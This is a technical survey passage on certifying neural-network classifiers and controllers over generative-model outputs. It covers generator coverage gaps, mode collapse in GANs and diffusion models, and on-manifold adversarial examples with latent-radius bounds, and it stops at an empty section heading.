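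A pixel margin adds one input for every pixel, so the number of inputs rises from d to d + n. For Katz and colleagues' taxiing controller, it would rise from 4 to 132. In the cGAN benchmark of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a generator feeds a second network that estimates the distance to the car ahead. The combined network has five inputs, one for the intended distance and four for the surroundings, and each specification limits them to small ranges. With a pixel margin, it would have those five inputs plus one for every pixel.

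These extra inputs loosen the bounds, because splitting every pixel's range into cells is as impractical here as it is for raw images. A practical verifier would split only the latent region and bound the whole pixel margin at once. Beyond a certain point, splitting the latent region more finely doesn't tighten the bounds, because the remaining looseness comes from e.

Looser bounds also produce more spurious counterexamples, which satisfy the verifier's approximation of the network but not the network itself. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* handles these by refining the approximation only around each one. But the enlarged set can also contain genuine counterexamples that no camera would record. Generator errors tend to follow a pattern, such as blurred edges, while e may be any pattern of the permitted size, including one that an attacker designed. A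 classifier that is right on every real image may therefore fail the test.

Geng and colleagues' experiments suggest that allowing more than one image per state can loosen a verifier's bounds considerably. They compared their decoders, which produce exactly one image per state, with conditional GANs that also take two latent numbers. The verifier's bounds on how well the system met its safety requirement were 1.9 to 69 times wider with the GANs, though some of the difference comes from the GANs' lower accuracy. For the decoders, bounding the image and the controller's response to it caused 67% to 78% of the total looseness on average, and most of the rest came from the equations of motion. Geng and colleagues did not test a pixel margin, which would add uncertainty to the image at every time step.

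Removing the latent variables, however, requires a larger margin, because the margin must then cover all the variation they would have represented. If a passing cloud darkens every pixel of a 96 by 96 image by 0.1, the image moves by a Euclidean distance of 9.6. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, instead use a few latent variables that each represent a physical quantity, such as the lighting. Their generator reproduces held-out simulated images more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. Their verification covers every image the generator produces from a given state under the permitted conditions, but no margin around those images. They state that the guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful.

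*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also models image variation in latent space. Its method brightens, darkens or blurs the training images, then verifies the controller over new latent regions built from the altered images. This covers two known disturbances, brightness changes and blur, without any pixel inputs, but it leaves out whatever the generative model fails to reproduce.

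Katz and colleagues' 2021 paper on their method left combining latent variation with pixel noise to future work. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) nearly requires that combination. It uses a conditional VAE as its generator and cites a theorem that, if training has brought the loss low enough, some latent vector of length at most α will with high probability yield an image within β of the real altered picture. But the paper verifies only the generated images. To cover the real picture, the latent region would have to include all vectors of length up to α, and the query would have to allow pixel changes of up to β.

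The theory in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that for every state and every condition of the surroundings, some latent vector gives an image within ε of the real one. According to the paper's theorem, the real system can then reach only states that are also reachable when the controller may receive any image within ε of a generated one. The printed proof treats the real image as one of the generated images, but using the set of all images within ε of a generated one repairs that step.

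The assumption covers every possible real image, so no finite collection of photographs can establish it. Ma and colleagues say that in practice it amounts to having enough training data and a rich enough generator, but they give no value for ε. Readers therefore cannot tell how far from the generated images the safety probabilities in the paper's experiments still apply.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) estimates a camera's position and orientation relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign. Its generator calculates the black-and-white image from the object's geometry and the camera's focal length and resolution, so it doesn't have to be learned. The estimation error stays below a certified bound if the object is fully visible and the real image differs from the calculated one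 by no more than a fixed amount of pixel noise.

They also require that any two camera positions that produce the same image lie close together. With this requirement, the guarantee applies to the true position, not only to the network's consistency. The approach depends on knowing the object's exact shape, which nobody can supply for handwriting or a whole street scene.

### Choosing the distance

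A useful distance should be small between images that look alike, and the network's certificate must be valid in that same distance. Pixel norms meet the second requirement but often fail the first. Three changes to a 28 by 28 picture of a digit illustrate this:

| Change | Euclidean distance | Largest pixel change | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.0 | 1.0 | A speck |
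| Every pixel moves 0.1 towards grey | 2.8 | 0.1 | Slightly lower contrast |
| A stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide moves one pixel sideways | 6.3 | 1.0 | Almost nothing |

By Euclidean distance, a generator that draws a stroke perfectly but one pixel too far left does worse than one that washes out the entire picture. Similarly, the largest error of the generator for the taxiing controller was only a slight change in the angle of the runway's edge line.

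The better pixel norm depends on how the generator errs. Limiting the largest pixel change suits small errors spread over the whole picture, while the Euclidean norm suits larger errors confined to a few pixels. A proof that allows each pixel to change by up to 0.1 also covers every change of Euclidean length 0.1, because no single pixel can change by more than the total length. For an image of 784 pixels, a Euclidean proof needs a radius of 2.8 to cover every change that the first proof allows.

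Perceptual distances are meant to match human judgement. A common one is ‖φ(x) − φ(G(z))‖, where φ is a feature network. By this measure, the slightly shifted stroke may be very close to the original. But f may respond to details that φ discards, so a small perceptual distance does not by itself limit the change in f.

The argument works again if f uses only the features, so that f(x) = h(φ(x)) for some smaller network h. If we certify a radius for h around φ(G(z)) and φ(x) lies within it, then f classifies x the same way as G(z). But φ may assign similar features to a 4 and a 9, and then the proof again guarantees a wrong answer on one of them.

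For a controller u, one can measure the difference in outputs directly as |u(x) − u(G(z))|. Geng and colleagues add a term for this difference when training their decoders, and their results show that image error can be a poor guide to the controller's behaviour. On a task in which a car must climb a hill, a decoder trained only to match images had a mean squared error of 0.0023, and the controller's outputs on real and decoded images differed by 0.248 on average. With the added term, the image error rose slightly to 0.0029, while the output error fell to 0.018.

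When Geng and colleagues gave this term too much weight, the image error grew to between 2.8 and 10.8 times its original value, though the controller's output remained accurate. Such a decoder fits one controller and may be useless for verifying another. The output errors are also averages over test images, but a proof needs a bound that holds for every image it covers. If engineers had such a bound, η, they could widen the proved range of commands by η on each side, without using a pixel distance or Lipschitz constant.

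## Real data that the generator leaves out

The distance-and-radius argument applies only when some generated image is close to the real one. Some real images have no generated image close to them, and a certificate implies nothing about the network's answer on those. Coverage is the share of real images that lie within a stated distance of some image generated from the certified region. If coverage is 97% at a distance of 1.2, the other 3% lie more than 1.2 away from every image generated from that region.

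### Three causes of limited coverage

Real images may be missing because the training set contained nothing like them. A generator trained only on dry runways is unlikely to produce a wet one. The generator may also have failed to learn part of its training set. This is called mode collapse, where a mode is a group of similar images that makes up a noticeable part of the data. GANs are prone to it because the discriminator classifies images by whether they look real, so a generator can do well by producing perfect plain 7s and no barred ones. Finally, engineers may exclude part of the latent space before verification. The generator can still produce the missing images, but the proof no longer covers them.

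Each cause requires a different check. Comparing generated images with the training set can expose mode collapse, but finding a gap in the training set requires real images from another source. The specification states any latent cut, though someone still has to find out which images the cut removed. The aircraft-taxiing study by Katz and colleagues involves all three causes.

### The taxiing study

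The controller steers a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan that taxis at 5 metres per second along one runway of Grant County International Airport. All the images came from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. Katz and colleagues sampled 10,000 aircraft states on a 200-metre stretch of the runway, up to 11 metres either side of the centreline and with headings within 30° of the runway's direction. They reduced each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels and set its average brightness to 0.5. The control network estimates the sideways position p and the heading error θ from the reduced image, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

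The conditional GAN does not take the distance travelled along the runway as an input. Its two latent numbers, each between −1 and 1, therefore have to represent whatever changes as the aircraft rolls forward, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.

This GAN was convolutional, while most verifiers require plain fully connected networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLUs. The team therefore used distillation, training a smaller network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to replace the GAN. For the proof, they divided position and heading into 128 ranges each, giving 16,384 cells, and the verifier bounded the steering angle in each cell over every permitted pair of latent numbers. They then used the equations of motion to find all the cells the aircraft might occupy one time step later.

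The first safety property was that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline. The team marked every cell beyond the edges as unsafe, then repeatedly marked every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one. The unmarked cells are provably safe. They include every sideways position on the runway when the heading error is reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway are those where the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. The analysis is formally inconclusive for these cells, but the aircraft probably has too little time to turn.

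The second property was that the controller guides the aircraft towards the centre of the runway. The set of reachable cells initially covered all runway positions with a heading error below 10°, then shrank and settled after 16 seconds at a small region around the centreline. Simulated runs from nine starting positions behaved in the same way, whether the controller received simulator images or generated ones.

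### The generator that lost the dashes

Katz and colleagues distilled the GAN into two small networks. They trained one adversarially, using the original GAN's discriminator. They trained the other with supervision to reproduce the original generator's image pixel by pixel from the same state and latent numbers, with a small additional reward for images that the discriminator classified as real. The supervised network's images closely matched the real ones. The adversarial network seemed to produce only views between two centreline dashes, so the dashes were missing from its runway.

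The training objectives probably explain this. A view between two dashes is realistic, so a discriminator that evaluates one image at a time has no basis for rejecting it. Supervised training counts a missing dash as an error whenever the original generator's image includes one.

To put a number on the difference, the team used the verifier a second time. For each training image oᵢ, which shows the aircraft in a known state sᵢ, it computed the distance to the nearest generated image:

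dᵢ = min over permitted z of ‖G(z, sᵢ) − oᵢ‖.

Recall at distance r is the share of training images for which dᵢ is at most r. A verifier is well suited to calculating this because it can bound the true minimum from above and below, whereas an ordinary search through latent space can get stuck at a poor match and make a covered image look uncovered. The supervised network's distances were smaller and less spread out than the adversarial network's. In the adversarial network's worst case, large parts of the dashed line were missing. The team used the supervised network for the safety proofs.

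### What the recall figures leave out

The recall figures are for the generator's training images, and its distances to new images may be larger. All of the training images came from the X-Plane simulator and from one stretch of one runway, so they contain no information about how X-Plane's images differ from a real camera's, or about the rest of the runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather conditions and times of day to future work, so a generator could match every training image exactly and still omit rain.

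The proof also didn't use the distances, since it took its steering ranges from generated images alone. A single recall curve doesn't show where the poorly matched images are. If 1% of the training images have no close match, those 100 images could all show the aircraft near the runway's edge, where a steering error matters most. With 10,000 random states spread over 16,384 cells of equal size, about half of the cells contain no training image, so no one has measured a distance there.

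After the first verification runs, the team found that the generator often produced artefacts when the latent numbers were near the edge of their range, so they narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This removed 36% of the latent square (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). They report that recall did not fall significantly, which suggests that the cut mostly removed unrealistic images or near-copies of images that remained. But the recall curve is based on 10,000 training images, so it would hardly change if a few of them had their best match in the discarded strip. The cut could also have removed realistic images on which the controller fails, and the final certificate would look no different. It would help to list the training images whose nearest match is farther away after the cut, and to run the controller on them.

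Such a cut can carry over into later proofs. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* uses the same small generator to analyse a controller that updates its steering continuously instead of once a second. It describes the two latent numbers as fluctuations in the environment, ranging from −0.8 to 0.8. Its method adds a margin of uncertainty for the difference between the joined network and a simpler linear model of it, but not for the difference between generated and real images.

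### Why a certificate cannot reveal an omission

Suppose one generator produces a set of images S from the certified region, and a second produces only a subset S′. Whatever is true of every image in S is also true of every image in S′, so losing images can't make a true universal certificate false. It can make a false certificate true if the lost images include all those that the network gets wrong.

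In the extreme case, a generator returns the same perfect 7 for every latent vector, and the verifier has only one image to check. In less extreme cases, the images vary less over the region, which tends to make the verifier's bounds tighter. Engineers who try several generators and keep the one for which the proof succeeds therefore tend to select a collapsed one. Katz and colleagues avoided this by choosing their generator for its image quality before attempting the proof. If they had used the generator that left out the dashes, the proof might have succeeded just as well, but it would have covered the controller only on images without dashes.

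Suppose 3% of the images that a taxiing aircraft's camera receives show glare on a wet runway. The generator never produces glare, and the controller f steers wrongly on every such image. On the other 97%, f steers correctly, and each real image has a generated image close to it. The universal certificate is then true, and the share certificate holds with δ = 0. Testing f on ten million generated images would reveal no failures, even though f fails on 3% of real images.

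The consequences for a whole taxi run depend on how the glare is distributed. If each image had an independent 3% chance of showing glare, the probability of at least one failure in 16 steering updates would be 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. More plausibly, wet conditions last, and 3% of runs show glare from start to finish. In those runs the controller is wrong at every step and never gets a good image to correct itself with. Nothing in the certificate shows which case applies.

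A test on 100 real images drawn at random from actual use would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, which would reveal the problem. But if the test images come from the same dry-weather collection as the training set, the test will miss the problem too.

The generator is also more likely to leave out images that the network under test, f, gets wrong if both learned from the same data. When a kind of image is rare in that data, both have few examples to learn from. The images that the generator leaves out may then be the ones f has learned worst, and its error rate on them would be higher than its average.

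### Omissions in GANs

Early evidence came from a test based on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Similarly, if a generator produces N different images with equal probability, a sample of about √N of them will probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, drew samples from GANs, used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs in each, and checked those pairs for duplicates by eye. Two GANs trained on celebrity faces produced a near-duplicate in at least half of all samples of about 400 faces. That suggests roughly 400², or 160,000, distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 photographs in the training set. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training photograph, so the generators had not simply memorised their data.

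A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 had an even chance of producing a duplicate in a sample of 500 images for aeroplanes and birds, but in a sample of only 50 for cars and frogs. This suggests that the GAN produces about 2,500 distinct cars, although the dataset contains 6,000.

Arora and Zhang connect these results to earlier theory, in which a discriminator with n parameters may be unable to tell the real distribution from one with about n·log n images, up to a factor that depends on the precision required. When they enlarged the discriminator, the estimated number of faces grew almost in proportion before levelling off. The test can underestimate variety, because a generator that returns a single image 10% of the time soon produces duplicates even if its other outputs are endlessly varied. It also does not show which kinds of image are missing, since 160,000 faces could include a few of every kind.

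*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) identified which objects GANs leave out. It used a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 object classes, to compare the area each class occupied in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. A GAN trained on photographs of churches generated too few people, cars and fences, and one trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, lamps and several types of furniture. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed only slightly on this measure, so sampling error does not explain the gaps. Newer GANs did better. A summary distance between real and generated bedrooms fell from 428.4 for the weakest of three models to 22.6 for the best, though the best still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

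The generators drew the scene as if the omitted objects had never been there, rather than blurring or distorting them, so the pictures still looked good. Looking through generated samples would not reveal the omission. This could be serious for a vehicle's controller, because a proof over generated streets without people does not cover the controller's response to a person in the road.

Bau and colleagues also tried to reconstruct individual photographs. A search through the latent space of a 15-layer generator quickly got stuck, so they searched instead for an input to its later layers. These layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, so if they cannot produce a person, neither can the generator. A failed search is still weaker evidence than a verifier's lower bound on the distance, because a better match might exist. But their method reconstructed the GAN's own images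 almost perfectly, so a faulty search is an unlikely explanation for the missing people.

### Omissions in diffusion models

Diffusion models cover real data better than GANs but still leave gaps. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) introduces a coverage score calibrated so that a set with 40% good images and 60% useless ones would score 0.4. Diffusion models outperformed GANs on all four of the paper's datasets, but the best models scored only about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of 70,000 faces. A GAN trained on about 110,000 chest X-rays scored 0.03. These scores also reflect how often each kind of image appears, so 0.4 does not mean that 60% of real images are missing.

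*CADMA* (2026) distinguishes real images that the generator leaves out from those it produces too rarely. It compares equal numbers of real and generated images in the feature space of a pretrained vision network and draws a neighbourhood around each real image. It then pairs real images with generated ones from their neighbourhoods, using each generated image at most once. A real image may have a partner, have only generated images nearby that are already paired with others, or have no generated image nearby. The paper reports the first two shares for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and subtracting them from 100% gives the last column.

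| Generator | Paired | Nearby images, but no partner | No generated image nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN (GAN, 2019) | 46.1% | 18.0% | 35.9% |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN, 2022) | 57.1% | 22.0% | 20.9% |
| LDM (diffusion, 2022) | 75.7% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| DiT-XL-2 (diffusion, 2023), standard guidance | 78.6% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| DiT-XL-2, strong guidance | 82.6% | 3.5% | 13.9% |

(The paper calls scarcity "mode dropping" and local overproduction "mode collapse", so its terms differ from the ones used here.)

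The last column matters most for a universal certificate, because a single nearby generated image may be enough to cover a real one. The percentages only roughly indicate coverage in the sense a proof needs. The method compares images by their features in a vision network rather than by their pixels, and it limits the size of the neighbourhoods, so even a second sample of real photographs would probably miss some unusual ones. *CADMA* examined a StyleGAN-XL model trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the real images without a generated neighbour included old-fashioned aircraft and roosters, while the model produced too many red cars.

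Other measurements give the same ranking. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists published recall values on ImageNet of 0.28 for a version of BigGAN, 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL and 0.57 for DiT-XL/2. Unlike Katz and colleagues' measure, this kind of recall counts a real image as covered if it lies within a neighbourhood around some generated image. *M3-Score* (2026) warns that this recall can rise when a generator drops modes, because the remaining images lie further apart and their neighbourhoods grow.

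Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for individual concepts that image generators omit. They gave the captions of real photographs to four text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and compared how strongly 32,000 automatically extracted visual concepts appeared in the photographs and the generated images. The models strongly suppressed some concepts, including bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and exaggerated others, including palm trees and wooden backgrounds. Because the photographs came from an evaluation set, the comparison alone cannot show whether a model dropped bird feeders or saw few of them in training.

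The number of modes in the data may also matter. In toy experiments with a grid of clusters, *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) found that an ordinary diffusion model fitted the data worse as the number of clusters rose from 9 to 900. Models that also received the cluster index fitted well throughout. This favours conditional generators like the one for the taxiing aircraft, at least for variation that the condition describes. The advantage may not extend to the dashes, which depended on the latent numbers rather than the condition.

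Settings chosen after training can narrow a diffusion model's output, much as a latent cut does. One such setting, guidance, exaggerates the effect of the prompt or category at each denoising step, usually to improve individual images. In the table above, strong guidance raised the share of paired images but also slightly raised the share with no generated image nearby. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, drew 256 images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. With strong guidance, the model satisfied more prompts reliably, but it also failed all 256 attempts on more prompts.

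They mainly studied distillation, which for diffusion models means training a student to produce images in a few steps instead of dozens. They compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks, scoring the best of k images for each prompt. With one image per prompt, the student scored higher in all 20 comparisons, but with up to 256 images, the teacher overtook it in 16 of them. For one teacher and its student, they also examined three prompts that both models always satisfied, and the teacher's images differed from one another 2.5 to 3.4 times as much as the student's.

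The loss of variety depended on the training objective. Wang and colleagues found it mainly in students trained to match the teacher's overall distribution, usually by minimising the divergence

KL(student ‖ teacher) = mean over the student's images of log(student's probability / teacher's probability).

This quantity is averaged over the student's own images, so it penalises omissions much less than it penalises images the teacher would rarely make. Suppose half of a teacher's runway pictures show a dash and the student produces only the other half, in the right proportions. The divergence is then only log 2, or about 0.69. With the roles of student and teacher reversed, it would be infinite. Students trained to produce the same final image as the teacher from the same starting noise kept more of the variety.

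The two distilled runway generators show the same pattern on a much smaller scale. The network trained to reproduce the original's image for each latent vector kept the dashes, while the one trained only to produce realistic images lost them. Verifiers need small networks, so distillation is often necessary, and a good coverage score for the large generator is only weak evidence that the small one used in the proof also covers the data well.

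## Adversarial examples within a generator's range

Even when the generator covers the real data well, a universal certificate is false if the classifier mislabels the image from a single latent vector. Researchers who searched the latent space for such vectors have found them close to most starting points, even for classifiers that make almost no errors on random samples. A theorem about the normal distribution explains part of this and limits the latent radius that anyone can certify.

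### What counts as an on-manifold adversarial example

Let x be a real image with label y, and let z be its latent vector, so that G(z) reproduces x at least approximately. A small latent move ζ gives a new image x̃ = G(z + ζ). Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, call x̃ an on-manifold adversarial example if

f(x̃) ≠ y, and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

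Here p(y | x̃) is the probability, under the real distribution, that the image x̃ has the label y. The second condition means that the true label is still y. Without it, if a 7 were changed into a 1, the classifier's correct answer of 1 would count as an error.

The name is accurate only if x̃ lies on the data manifold. If no camera or scanner would record x̃, the probability p(y | x̃) has no definite value. An imperfect generator guarantees only that x̃ lies in its range. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their examples, such as an oddly shaped letter A, are not strictly on the true manifold.

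Three other kinds of error are easy to confuse with this one:

| Kind of error | Limit on the change | Does a universal latent-space certificate exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test error | No change; the image comes straight from the test set | Only if the image happens to be in the certified set |
| Pixel-space adversarial example | Small change to the pixels | Almost never, because the change leaves the generator's range |
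| On-manifold adversarial example | Small latent move that keeps the true label | Yes, if the new latent vector is in the certified region |
| Unrestricted adversarial example | No limit on distance, but a person would still give the intended label | Only if the same generator produces it from the certified region |

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses "unrestricted" in this sense, for examples that need not satisfy any norm constraint.

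### Searching the latent space

The search is an ordinary gradient attack with the latent move as its variable:

maximise L(f(G(z + ζ)), y) over all ζ with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η.

L is the classifier's training loss, which is high when f has little confidence in y. The procedure has five steps.

1. Encode x to obtain z, and choose a random starting move ζ within the bound.
2. Decode z + ζ, run the classifier on the resulting image and compute the loss.
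3. Differentiate the loss through both networks, and change ζ slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If any coordinate of ζ now exceeds η, cut it back to η.
5. Repeat until the classifier's answer is no longer y, then check that the image still shows y.

Stutz and colleagues allowed each of ten latent coordinates to change by up to 0.3, with up to 40 steps per attempt. To avoid checking every label by eye, they trained a separate generator for each class and labeled each example with the class of the generator that produced it.

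If the search succeeds inside the certified region, it refutes the certificate. A failed search proves nothing, because gradient steps can get stuck.

### Letters with a known manifold

To study errors without an imperfect generator, Stutz and colleagues built a dataset called FONTS. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates at random. The program is the generator, so its range is exactly the data manifold. For handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and celebrity faces (CelebA), they had to train generators that combine a VAE with a GAN.

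Stutz and colleagues first attacked the pixels, changing each by up to 0.3. When they looked for the FONTS image closest to each adversarial example, they almost always recovered the original picture, so the attacks had moved almost perpendicular to the manifold. They attribute this to training, because a well-trained classifier has nearly the same low loss everywhere along the manifold, and the loss therefore rises fastest in directions that leave it.

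They found that on-manifold examples were significantly harder to obtain. The successful ones usually changed the pixels more than an ordinary attack does, and the changes had a recognisable meaning, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

They also trained the same classifier on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of latent attacks fell together. The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed, and for a fully connected network it stayed near 100%. They concluded that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new images from the same distribution.

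The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to their learned generator, whose on-manifold examples did not resemble the classifier's real errors closely enough. Training on these examples also improved accuracy significantly on FONTS, less on EMNIST, and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST.

In the experiments, on-manifold robustness improves as test error falls, but the two measure different things. Test error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong, while robustness depends on how far a typical image is from the nearest error. A classifier can have an extremely low test error and still have errors near almost every image.

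### Rare errors close to most inputs

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with an artificial task. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network must classify each input by its sphere. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million new ones and observed no errors. Yet a gradient search restricted to the spheres found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

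A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network makes no errors if every αᵢ lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 coefficients were outside that range, but the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point has a little of its length in every direction, so coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An error requires a point with much of its length along a few of the directions whose coefficients are out of range. With unlimited training data, the same network learned 500 correct coefficients and had no errors, so the errors are not inevitable.

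Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.10. To double it, one must reduce the error rate to about 1 in 600,000. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were all close to the limit for their error rates.

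This limit does not necessarily apply to photographs. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of digits, yet the average pixel distance from a digit to the set is 6.59. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was 1.3. Digit images vary far more in some directions than in others, so errors at the extreme of a high-variance direction can be far from most digits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says that the sphere result alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

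Latent vectors usually do follow a distribution to which such a limit applies. Engineers choose a standard normal, which varies equally in every direction.

### How large a latent radius can be

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, base their analysis on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose that a generator produces only 7s and that f mislabels a share δ of them. Let a = Φ⁻¹(δ). Then at least a share

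Φ(a + η)

of latent draws lie within Euclidean distance η of a latent vector whose image f mislabels.

The inequality holds because, among all sets with the same probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the fewest draws within η of it. If the errors fill a half-space with probability Φ(a), moving its boundary outward by η gives a half-space with probability Φ(a + η). If the errors form any other set with the same probability, at least as many draws lie within η of an error. The inequality does not depend on the design of f, the smoothness of G or the number of latent coordinates.

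| Share of generated images that f mislabels | Half of draws are this close to an error | 90% of draws | 99% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.61 | 4.65 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 5.00 | 6.05 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 6.03 | 7.08 |

These are maximum distances, and the errors may be much closer. A latent vector with d coordinates typically has a length of about √d, or 22.6 for 512 coordinates. If f mislabels 1% of the images from a generator with 512 latent coordinates, then for half of all draws, the nearest error is within about a tenth of the vector's length.

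A sound proof cannot cover a region that contains an error, so a certified latent radius cannot exceed the distance to the nearest error. With a 1% error rate, at most half of the draws can have a certified radius above 2.33. The same limit applies to the half-width h of the box-shaped regions that verifiers often use, since a box that lets each coordinate vary by h in either direction contains a ball of radius h.

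The inequality also implies that a neighbourhood certificate can cover a radius of 2 around 99% of draws only if the error rate on generated images is at most Φ(−2.33 − 2), about 1 in 130,000. A test on 10,000 generated images is too small to confirm this, because it would probably find no errors even if the rate were 1 in 50,000, which is too high. If f makes no errors on the generator's 7s, the inequality sets no limit.

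The main theorem of Fawzi and colleagues concerns a generator that produces every class, and the distance to a changed answer rather than to an error. For K equally common classes, with a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K), the share of draws within η of a different answer is at least

K·[Φ(a + η) − Φ(a)].

With ten digits, half of all draws lie within 0.36 of a different answer and 90% lie within 1.04. A perfect classifier must satisfy these limits too, because a 7 and a 1 have different correct answers and their latent regions have to meet. The theorem therefore shows that regions with a constant answer are small when one latent space contains all the digits, not that every classifier has errors near most images. A separate generator for each digit removes this restriction, and only the limits from actual errors remain.

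Fawzi and colleagues compared the theorem's bound with distances measured using GANs that had 100 latent coordinates. According to the theorem, at least a quarter of generated images lie within about 0.16 of an image that the classifier labels differently. For three classifiers of house numbers, a search found such an image within 0.061 to 0.066 for a quarter of the generated images. For three CIFAR-10 classifiers, the distances were 0.025 to 0.036.

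Multiplying these latent limits by a Lipschitz constant L of the generator converts them into pixel limits. Fawzi and colleagues extend the result to imperfect generators. Let w be the smallest average pixel distance the generated images would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. For ten equally common classes, the average distance from a real image to the nearest image the classifier labels differently is then at most 0.47L + w. This is an upper limit on robustness for real images, so it doesn't guarantee that a classifier is robust. The pixel limits can be loose. For house numbers, the theorem's limit for a quarter of the images was 36% of an image's length, but the search found changes of only about 3% within the GAN's range that altered the classifier's answer.

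### Pixel robustness and latent robustness

Since latent distances depend so strongly on the error rate, training a classifier to resist pixel noise may do little to increase them. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) tests this with a set of latent measures. Two are the classifier's accuracy on generated images and its accuracy on reconstructions of real ones. A third is its accuracy on one reconstructed image after random changes to the image's latent vector. The others use a gradient search to find the smallest latent move that produces a wrong answer. One can average these distances or count how often they exceed a threshold.

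Before each search, the method shrinks the latent vector slightly towards the origin, because the search tends to lengthen the vector and the generator has had little training on unusually long ones. The shrinkage comes from the method's model of natural variation, which replaces z by (z + εu)/√(1 + ε²), where u is random normal noise. Dividing by the square root keeps the overall distribution of latent vectors unchanged.

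They trained five classifiers on each of three datasets. For "robust" training, they added visible random noise to the training images, which takes less computation than training on adversarial examples. The table compares a standard classifier with a noise-trained one. Each distance is averaged over real images (reconstructed ones in the latent case) and divided by the square root of the number of coordinates.

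| Dataset | Test accuracy, standard → noise-trained | Pixel distance to a wrong answer | Latent distance to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.2% → 99.1% | 0.089 → 0.170 | 0.361 → 0.363 |
| CelebA faces (male or female) | 97.5% → 96.8% | 0.0041 → 0.0143 | 0.091 → 0.084 |
| LSUN scenes (bedroom or church) | 98.0% → 93.5% | 0.0031 → 0.0167 | 0.095 → 0.084 |

Noise training multiplied the pixel distance by 3.5 on faces and by more than 5 on scenes, while the latent distance fell slightly on both. Across the five classifiers, latent robustness on these two datasets tracked ordinary accuracy rather than pixel robustness, consistent with Stutz and colleagues' results. On MNIST, however, pixel and latent robustness rose together.

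Fawzi and colleagues tested a classifier trained on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it resisted pixel changes ten times as large as a standard network of the same type did, but latent moves only 20% longer, and its error rate was 16.0% instead of 3.9%. Training against pixel changes can therefore help a little in latent space, while making the classifier considerably less accurate.

All these latent distances are estimates from searches, so the nearest error may be closer. Some of the errors may also reflect flaws in the generator more than flaws in the classifier. With the milder of two shrinkage settings, roughly half of the smallest successful moves on CelebA produced images with visible artefacts, even though the new latent vectors were more probable than the original ones.

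### Searches with diffusion models

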